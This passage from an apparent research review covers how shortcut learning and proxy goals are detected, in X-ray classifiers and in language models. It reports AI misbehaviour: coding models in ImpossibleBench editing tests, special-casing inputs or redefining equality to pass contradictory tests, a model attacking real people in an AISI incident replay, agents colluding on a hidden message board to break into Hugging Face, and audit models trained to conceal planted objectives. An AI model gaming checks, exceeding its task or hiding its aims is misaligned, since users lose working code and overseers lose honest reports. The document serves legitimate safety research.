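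Further training on about 2,200 unmarked films hardly changed this. Such training does not penalize use of the symbols, since they never appear on those films. The network first trained to match X-rays with written reports relied less on the symbols, but it scored 0.648, still well below the 0.819 of an equivalent network that had never trained on them. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols predicted disease more strongly than most real shortcuts would.

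### Varying how much a network encodes

A tester cannot stamp a patient's age onto a film or cover it up, because age affects the whole image. Age also affects the risk of many diseases, so some use of it may be legitimate. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed the network instead of the images.

They gave a disease classifier a second output that predicts the patient's age. Both outputs use the same internal summary of the image, and training adjusts the weights w that produce this summary:

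w := w − α · (∂L_disease/∂w + λ · ∂L_age/∂w)

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training for the disease. A positive λ increases the information about age in the summary. A negative λ reverses the age part of the update, so training reduces that information. Training with 25 values of λ and five random starting points for each value produced 125 networks.

To measure how much age information a network contained, researchers froze it and trained a simple model to predict age from its summary of each image. For an ordinary network trained to detect fluid around the lungs, the predictions were off by an average of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age every time gave an average error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years.

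They then measured how steeply each network's rates of correct detection and false alarm changed with the patient's age. If age is acting as a shortcut, networks that contain more information about it should make more uneven errors. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, with a positive number meaning that they rise together:

| Condition and training data | Age gap between patients with and without it | Correlation |
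|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, skewed data | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced data | Close to zero | −0.12 |
| Acne, original data | 18.6 years | 0.18 |

Like the prevalence experiment of Zech and colleagues, the experiments in the first three rows change the strength of a correlation in the training data and measure the effect. The shortcut became stronger when the training data was skewed and disappeared when it was balanced. In a separate experiment on enlarged hearts, the correlation for race was 0.47.

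Acne had the largest age gap, and the networks contained a lot of information about age and performed unevenly across ages. But changing the amount of age information had no statistically significant effect on how unevenly they performed. Brown and colleagues conclude that the uneven performance mainly had another cause, possibly that acne looks different in older people. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the correlation of 0.18 for acne (p = 0.07) is not much smaller than the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that counted as shortcut learning in the original chest data.

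Their comparison between datasets is more convincing. It covered networks from which age could be predicted to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average disparity per decade of age was 1.6% for networks trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on skewed data. The networks contained similar amounts of information about age but used it very differently. As with Rahbar's brain scans, finding the information in a network did not show that the network relied on it.

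The method requires researchers to name an attribute and have records of it for the patients. It also requires training many networks, and nobody is likely to train 125 versions of a leading language model to test one suspected shortcut. Researchers testing language models have mostly changed the input instead.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Unit tests are usually used to check code written by language models. These short programs run the code and compare its output with the expected output. The developer's intended goal is code that does what the instructions describe. Passing the tests is a natural proxy goal, and when the tests are correct, the same code meets both goals.

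*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates solving a task from exploiting its tests by making the tests contradict the instructions. A task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to answer that 7 is not prime. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, for example by adding a line that gives the wrong answer for 7. The benchmark is therefore a negative control in which the pass rate should be zero.

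The researchers altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. In one version they changed the expected result of a single test, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench they also ran the original correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests, and discarded any task that either solution passed. The instructions told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

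GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one altered test. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. These models date from 2025, so the rates do not describe current ones, but the method applies to any model that writes code.

Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, despite being told not to. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised the test inputs, that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly, or that redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. The researchers did not have to predict these methods, because any pass was evidence of cheating.

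However, a pass does not always show that a model has a settled preference for the score. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases when the instructions asked for a function that met the specification and passed all the tests, but in only 1% when they told it to stop and report a flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. A model given the first instruction might reasonably have concluded that the user wanted the tests to pass even if the function violated the specification.

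Confusion about the instructions is a much weaker explanation for cheating on the software repairs. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the contradictory repairs under strict instructions, compared with 66% under looser ones. Letting models end the task immediately by reporting an error had a larger effect. When the researchers told them to submit a particular phrase if they found one, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. In the original set-up, a model that reported the error still had to make further attempts, so some of the cheating may have occurred because models had no honest way to finish.

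Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests, which reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. This protects the user but may not change the model's goal, since the model might still cheat if it could read the tests. Developers looking for a proxy goal can learn more from the version with visible tests.

### Replaying an incident with different facts

Paired edits can also test the reason a model gives for its behaviour. In the AISI incident of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people and described them as simulated characters in its test. If that mistake had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

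Järviniemi and colleagues made this correction in their simulated replay. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its record into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before an important step in the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, each stating or suggesting that the target was a real person with no part in the evaluation, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns.

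Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they asked it directly about the situation, it needed only about four additions, on average, before it said more often than not that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person.

The model probably did read the edited summaries, because when the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, at roughly 4% to 30%. Changing the information about the victim had no such effect, but the attack rate had started at its maximum, so those facts could have weakened the tendency somewhat without producing a visible drop.

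The replay is good evidence that a lack of information does not explain why Mythos 5 attacked. The model's actual goal is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues think its reasoning was probably biased towards completing the assigned task, but the same results could come from a model that responds to explicit prohibitions and gives little weight to other harms. The three runs in which it ignored the prohibition fit the task-bias explanation better. The researchers did not have details of the model's training, and they describe their evidence about causes as indirect.

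They also ran eight models, including Mythos 5, through 100 other simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but when its written reasoning included a reason for this, the reason was usually a practical obstacle rather than harm or the limits of the task. Editing the scenarios further to remove these obstacles could show whether GPT-5.5 would then attack.

### Problems with edits

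An edit can produce an image unlike any in the classifier's training data. A drain pasted onto an X-ray may have hard edges that no real drain has, and those edges may change the classifier's answer. *RoentMod* (2026) edits chest X-rays with a generative model, and the results can look more natural than a pasted object. But a generative model learns from real X-rays which features tend to occur together. If it adds a drain and also makes the lung look re-expanded, the tester cannot tell which change affected the classifier's answer.

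Text is easy to edit, but it is hard to change only one part of its meaning. Telling a model that its target is a real person also hints that it may be doing something wrong and that somebody is checking. In the replay, that hint should have made the model more cautious, so the lack of any drop in attacks is more striking. If the rate had fallen, the researchers would have had trouble telling whether the model was responding to the risk to a real person or to signs of a test.

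A model may also recognise the edit as part of an evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it suspected a simulation too often for the result to be interpretable. In the 100 other scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered that the test might be about alignment in only 2% of its runs of those scenarios, although it identified that purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replay, but its good behaviour is harder to interpret because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

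A paired edit requires a hypothesis about the proxy. A developer who suspects sycophancy, for example, can submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the feedback. For a negative control, the tester only needs to know the legitimate way to succeed and how to block it. In a coding task, a contradictory test can do this. An open request, such as one for career advice, has many good answers, and there is no agreed way to remove every legitimate reason for giving one.

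## Saliency maps and other ways of looking inside

Researchers have tried looking inside the network to find cues that nobody suspects yet. Saliency maps, the usual tool in medical imaging, highlighted text and arrows on the COVID-19 X-rays.

### How a gradient map works

During training, a computer calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The simplest saliency map applies the same calculation to the pixels and leaves the weights alone:

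value at pixel p = |∂F_c / ∂x_p|

F_c is the network's score for a class c, such as pneumothorax, and x_p is the brightness of pixel p. A pixel is bright on the map if making it slightly lighter or darker would change the score a lot. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

The map shows only how small changes to the image affect the score, so it can miss an important feature. For example, a network's score might be min(1, 4d), where d is the brightness of a chest drain on a scale from 0 to 1. On a film with d = 0.5, the score is 1, and it stays at 1 if the drain is slightly brighter or fainter. The gradient is therefore zero and the drain doesn't appear on the map, even though erasing it would lower the score to 0.

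Integrated Gradients fixes this by fading the image in from a blank one, usually all black. It averages the gradient over the fade and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. In the example, the gradient is 4 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second, so the average is 2, and 2 × 0.5 gives 1, the whole score. However, if the starting image is black, a pixel that is also black in the real image does not change during the fade, so the method gives it a value of zero however much the network depends on it. This can be a problem for pneumothorax, which is air in the wrong place, because air is black on an ordinary X-ray.

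Several other methods start from the same derivatives. SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative contributions at each layer as it works backwards through the network. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes Grad-CAM as using the gradient in the network's final convolutional layer and then enlarging the resulting map to the size of the X-ray.

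All these maps show where in an image a network is sensitive, but not which feature it is responding to there. A bright patch over the lung could come from the edge of a collapsed lung, a drain, or the texture of a particular scanner's images. The maps also aren't much help with contrast or sharpness, which, like the inverted colours at Mount Sinai, aren't confined to one part of the image.

Some saliency maps may not describe the network. *Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which explanations stayed much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Such a map must come largely from the image, because a random network has learned nothing about the disease.

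### Heatmaps against radiologists

Heatmaps are meant to let doctors check whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested these maps by comparing seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten common findings on chest X-rays. All seven did consistently worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

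Grad-CAM also located disease better when the model was more confident in its diagnosis. The maps are therefore least reliable when the model is uncertain, which is when a doctor would most want to check its work.

The comparison does not directly measure how well a map exposes shortcuts. Suppose a network detects pneumothorax only by the drain. A perfectly accurate map would highlight the drain and score badly, because the radiologist outlined the collapsed lung. A poor map of a sound network would also score badly, and someone who has only the map and the outline could not tell the two cases apart.

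### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the shortcuts themselves. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and pictures of dogs into ten breeds. In each experiment they added an artefact to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the artefact if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as sound if the score was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

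The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag marks the tag and nothing else. The researchers measured how closely real maps resembled the ideal one, using a standard index of visual similarity. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays that contained the artefact:

| Method | Network relying on the tag | Sound network, tag present | Network relying on the blur |
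|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The first column shows that all four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not. With the plain gradient, the similarity was 0.65 for the flawed network and 0.56 for the sound one. A single map that highlights the tag is therefore only weak evidence of a shortcut. Guided Backpropagation marked the tag most clearly in both cases, perhaps because it tends to pick out sharp edges regardless of what the network has learned.

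None of the methods marked the blur reliably, even though the researchers knew where to look. The results for knees were similar, with scores of 0.47 to 0.76 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.31 for the blur.

An engineer who has never heard of the tag may look only at films without it. On those films, the maps of flawed and sound networks had a similarity of 0.75 under Guided Backpropagation, so the two looked much alike. With the other three methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps would not reveal the shortcut either, but those scores count as weak similarity on their own scale. With these methods, the problem may be that nobody would know which differences between the maps indicated a shortcut.

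The study also tested two methods that don't produce heatmaps. The first, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images that contain the concept, and a simple classifier learns to separate the network's internal activity on those images from its activity on others. The classifier gives a direction in the space of internal activity, and TCAV calculates how the class score would change if the activity moved in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results did not distinguish flawed networks from sound ones.

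The second method ranks training images by their influence on a given prediction. If a network relies on the tag, the most influential images for a tagged film tend to have the tag too. But the user has to choose a tagged film and then notice what the influential images have in common.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

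| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led the unwarned participants to reject the flawed model. Among the warned participants, only those who saw TCAV rejected it. SmoothGrad and TCAV helped unwarned participants a little, since those who saw either one gave the flawed model a 3 and the sound one a 4. But a 3 is neutral and would probably not stop a hospital from buying the software. The study also used images of dogs, so it cannot show how radiologists would do with X-rays.

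### Replies to the negative results

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to how Adebayo and colleagues scored the maps. In their test on simple shapes, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, compared with 1 for a perfect heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between pairs of random images, so their figures may be less distorted, but the objection shows that the index needs a baseline.

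Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each kind of artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind, then had to tell which of the remaining 60 relied on the artefact. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on another. On the second collection, it did nearly as well with heatmaps of images that had no artefact and came from classes the artefact had never marked, although people could find nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

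So a heatmap can contain the information even if no one can see it. But building the classifier required 70 examples of networks with the shortcut it was meant to detect. A user doesn't need to know the shortcut, but whoever builds the classifier must already have planted that shortcut in other networks.

Sun and colleagues designed a network, Attri-Net, that makes the explanation part of the calculation. For each disease, it produces a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of that disease. It then calculates the diagnosis from that map alone, using a simple formula, so the map cannot leave out anything the formula uses. Averaging the maps for a disease shows what the network generally relies on to diagnose it. Delzer and Bender call this a global explanation, as opposed to a local one for a single decision. When Sun and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays,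 the global explanations revealed them. The method is useful for designing a new classifier, but it cannot explain one that already exists.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, search for shortcuts in an existing network's internal activity. Like TCAV, their method represents a shortcut as a direction h. Each image x then gets a score

s = h · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for the image. A person inspects the images with the highest scores and corrects their labels, and the computer recalculates the direction. This can turn a handful of examples into a labelled set, and it can in principle represent a slight shift in brightness, which has no location in the image.

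The method finds its first examples by looking for unusual images or internal features. A person then has to decide whether each one is a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that an automatic search for directions is not guaranteed to find the one that matters. They also warn that the direction that best separates two sets of images may not be the direction of the shortcut, because other differences between the sets can influence it.

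### What a network encodes and what it uses

If a direction in a network's activity corresponds to a feature, the network encodes that feature, but the network's answers may not depend on it, as Brown and colleagues found with age.

Race is the best-known example in radiology. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which human experts cannot do. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. No single part of the body accounted for the result, and neither did body mass index, which predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55.

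This proves that the information is in the images, so removing race from the hospital records does not prevent a network from using it. But a network trained to detect pneumonia might not encode race at all. Showing that a network does use race would take an experiment like the one on age.

Pedersen and colleagues' study of MedCLIP raises the same question. They attached 17 probes (simple classifiers) to successive layers of MedCLIP's image network and trained them to detect pneumothorax in the NIH films, keeping the network itself fixed. The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. The probes' confidence on the pneumothorax films rose sharply only from the 13th of the network's 16 blocks. That fits earlier experiments with artificial images, in which shortcuts with a definite location appeared in later layers and diffuse noise in earlier ones.

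The gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the two figures probably measure different things. If Pedersen and colleagues had compared both groups of pneumothorax films with the same negative films, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, about 0.830, but they report 0.839. They therefore seem to have compared films showing drains only with other films showing drains, and films without drains only with others without them. A classifier that detected only drains would then score 0.5 in both groups, and the gap would be zero. A better test would compare patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

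The labels are another problem. A program labelled the drains on the negative films, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that it was unreliable. In three of five images they examined closely, they found a drain the program had missed. The program may also have marked drains that weren't there, since it marked them on 46% of the negative test films, whereas only about 15% to 23% of comparable patients at Stanford had one.

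Even with perfect labels, the probes' results would be better evidence about the probes than about MedCLIP. Each probe is a new classifier trained on the NIH films, so it may rely on drains that MedCLIP's own predictions ignore. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which MedCLIP and five similar models, with no probes added, did better on films with drains. That is more direct evidence about MedCLIP, though patients with drains may also differ in other ways.

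### Reading a language model's activity

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer and for every token. Single numbers in these lists are hard to interpret, because one can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite each list as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

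Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. The autoencoder may have far more features than the original list has numbers, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong.

Unlike TCAV, sparse autoencoders require no list of concepts in advance, so they could help find proxy goals that nobody has thought of. But the names given to their features are interpretations, and a proxy goal may not correspond to any one feature. A goal should also persist through a whole task, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder works token by token. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes an early experiment with autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation.

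Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It later explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving specific safety problems.

Other tools translate activations into words. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Like a saliency map, it uses derivatives, but it averages them over many positions in a text. Noise is a problem here too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the gradients at some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate lens for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

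A natural language autoencoder produces whole descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original:

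activation → description → reconstructed activation

A description that leaves out important information should make the reconstruction worse. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

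Such checks are necessary because the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or even readable. A false sentence can survive if it helps the second copy reconstruct the numbers, or if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Even an accurate description shows only what the activation encodes. If it mentions a test, the researcher has to find out separately whether the model would have acted differently without believing it was being tested.

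One way to test whether an internal representation affects a model's behaviour is to change its activation and observe what the model does. For example, researchers can weaken the direction that represents "this is a test" and count how often the model then misbehaves. Not every feature has a clear effect when changed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports an early result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing it will have a clear effect.

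*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. The team has since turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved more tractable, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its production models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

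One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read activations are therefore becoming more necessary, though they are not yet dependable.

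### A motive in the agents' own words

Written reasoning can still be informative, especially after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why. The small investigating team spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

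METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to get the answers.

No saliency map could have suggested this, because such a motive connects many actions over several days. The messages are somewhat better evidence than private reasoning, since other agents read and acted on them. But a stated reason can be wrong. In the AISI replay, for example, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack after researchers had corrected the mistake that supposedly justified it.

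Researchers could test whether the agents attacked mainly to learn the scoring rules by repeating the evaluation in simulation and giving some agents the full rules at the start. If that was the main motive, the informed agents should have much less reason to attack. If they attack as often as the others, the motive was probably something else.

Even confirming that the agents were interested in scoring would not show what their goal was. An agent with the proxy goal of a high score would be interested in the scoring rules, but so might an agent that aimed to do the task properly and was unsure what its developers expected. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a case where the scoring rule rewards something the instructions forbid, as in the coding tasks with contradictory tests.

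### Whether a goal has a location

A side marker occupies a few hundred pixels in the corner of a film, so an engineer can cover it and run the classifier again to see whether its output changes. A proxy goal doesn't occupy a particular region of the input, and it may not have a specific location in the network either.

The CoinRun agent shows the difficulty. It had learned to run right, while its critic valued the wall. A researcher who found the wall represented in the critic might wrongly conclude that the agent's goal was to reach it. Running right might not be represented as a goal anywhere. It could result from many small habits, such as jumping when an obstacle is near and otherwise moving right. Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this.

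A proxy goal may therefore be more like contrast or sharpness than like a marker. It would affect everything the model does, and no single input or component would contain it. It could still be detectable, because even a slight shift in brightness can correspond to a direction in a network's activations. But researchers would need more evidence than a feature with a suggestive name to conclude that they had found a goal.

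Suppose researchers find a direction in a coding agent that seems to represent "make the tests pass". The tests also matter to an agent with the intended goal, so the direction will be active whichever goal the agent has. The researchers could weaken it on tasks where the tests contradict the instructions. If the direction encodes the proxy goal, the agent should cheat less and report the contradiction more often. It should still be able to solve ordinary tasks, since an agent that can no longer write code will also cheat less. Weakening a random direction by the same amount should not have these effects. The result should also hold on kinds of tasks the researchers did not use to find the direction, because something that affects behavior in only one benchmark is more like a habit than a goal.

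A direction that met all these conditions would be good evidence that the researchers had located the proxy goal, or at least something they could use to control it. Failing to find one in a real model is harder to interpret, because the model may have no proxy goal, its proxy goal may be spread across many components, or the tool may have missed it. To learn whether a tool misses goals, researchers have to try it on a model whose goal they already know.

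## Planting a known flaw to test the detector

Researchers find out what a detector misses by testing it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps this way by planting tags, stripes and blur. The flaws planted in language models are often broader, such as a hidden loyalty or a habit of flattery, so an investigator has to work out what to look for as well as where to look.

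### How a blind trial works

In a blind trial, one group trains a flaw into a model and confirms that the model shows it. A second group uses an agreed set of tools to investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. The first group then compares the second group's conclusion with the planted flaw.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was to earn high scores from flawed reward models, the networks that score replies during training. Anthropic describes the model as trained to exploit these networks' systematic biases and conceal that it did so. The same reply usually earns a high score and helps the user, so a few ordinary conversations would reveal little.

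Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, without access to its weights or training data. Teams also differ in skill, so this one failure cannot show how much the missing access mattered.

An AI agent can repeat a trial with no memory of the answer, which a person cannot do. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that replaced the human teams. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success, which fits the fourth team's failure. Anthropic had used this trial to develop the agents, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar model.

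### AuditBench

One hidden objective is too few to compare tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others need a particular context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Two resemble proxies that arise in real training: agreeing with users who are wrong, and writing code that checks for its test cases while presenting it as a complete solution.

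The researchers trained four models for each behaviour. Two were trained on demonstrations, which are sample conversations where the model shows the behaviour, and two on 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional AI system, PRISM-4, that behaves this way. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker method on half of the models and a stronger one on the rest.

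The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it named ten possible behaviours, and a judge model checked whether any of them matched the planted one. The investigator made 16 attempts with each tool on every model, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also use its internal activity. These were some of the results:

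| Tool added to plain conversation | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

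The best tool gives the target a fragment of text to continue, outside the usual chat format. The helper model writes many varied fragments, so the investigator doesn't have to think of them. Without a helper, none of the first three tools improved on plain conversation.

The figure of 58.0% conceals a large difference between models. On the two groups of document-trained models, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts. All four groups are the same size, so its average on the demonstration-trained models, x, follows from

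(86.6 + 82.6 + 2x) / 4 = 58.0

which gives about 31%. A model that has trained on documents about its own flaw may simply reproduce them when it continues a text. A developer has no reason to expect a proxy goal from ordinary training to come with such documents.

The five white-box tools helped only on some models. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference on the corresponding demonstration-trained models. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with the tools.

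Still, a white-box tool sometimes made a large difference. Plain conversation revealed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 of 16 by showing features related to AI governance. Two of the black-box tools, when used with a helper, revealed it in 15.

If a planted flaw hardly ever shows, an investigator who reports nothing unusual may be right, but the trial will count the report as a failure. Before using 13 AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required each to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unaltered model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues, who based their main results on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, found that every planted behaviour was stronger than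 in the original.

### Evidence that the investigator does not use

A tool can produce good evidence without making the investigator more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that the investigator neglects its tools. In two thirds of its attempts with the text-continuation tool and no helper, it didn't use the tool at all. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

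A tool can also distract the investigator. Using plain conversation, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. With Petri's summaries, it succeeded in 37, because it relied on the summaries and questioned the target about a third as often. The same summaries raised its success on deference to users from 17 to 41. Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued those false admissions.

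Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. For the model that recognised test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of checking how the model handled tests. Many people in the dog-breed study of saliency maps had similar trouble using an explanation to reach a judgement.

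Developers therefore have to test a tool with whoever will use it. The gap may narrow as investigators improve, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the trial. AuditBench's ranking of tools could then change, because a better investigator might need less help writing prompts and get more from the white-box tools.

### Planted biases in clinical reasoning

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted shortcuts closer to those in radiology. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients.

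To confirm a bias, they compared answers to 50 questions that mentioned the relevant feature with answers to 50 that described a different kind of patient. A model that recommends aggressive treatment to everyone would often choose the "biased" answer in both sets, so only a difference between the sets shows that the patient's age matters. The spurious score follows the same logic, but it compares each case before and after an edit instead of comparing two matched sets of cases.

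| Planted bias | Biased answers required with the feature | Allowed without it | Versions that passed | Biased answers whose reasoning used the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patient, low dose | At least 60% | At most 30% | 61 of 162 | 79% |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | At least 75% | At most 5% | 59 of 162 | 44% |
| Young patient, aggressive treatment | At least 60% | At most 30% | 43 of 279 | 9% |

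Only 163 of the 603 versions passed this check. Without it, most of the trial would have tested the auditor on models whose bias was too weak or did not depend on the patient.

The auditor, another language model, was told that the target might or might not be biased. It began with ten of the target's answers and could then write cases of its own. To avoid giving the auditor a shortcut, Wang and colleagues chose examples so that the target's accuracy was similar with and without the bias, which is possible because a young patient sometimes does need aggressive treatment. If the biased answers had all been wrong and the others right, the auditor could have found the bias just by looking for a pattern in the errors.

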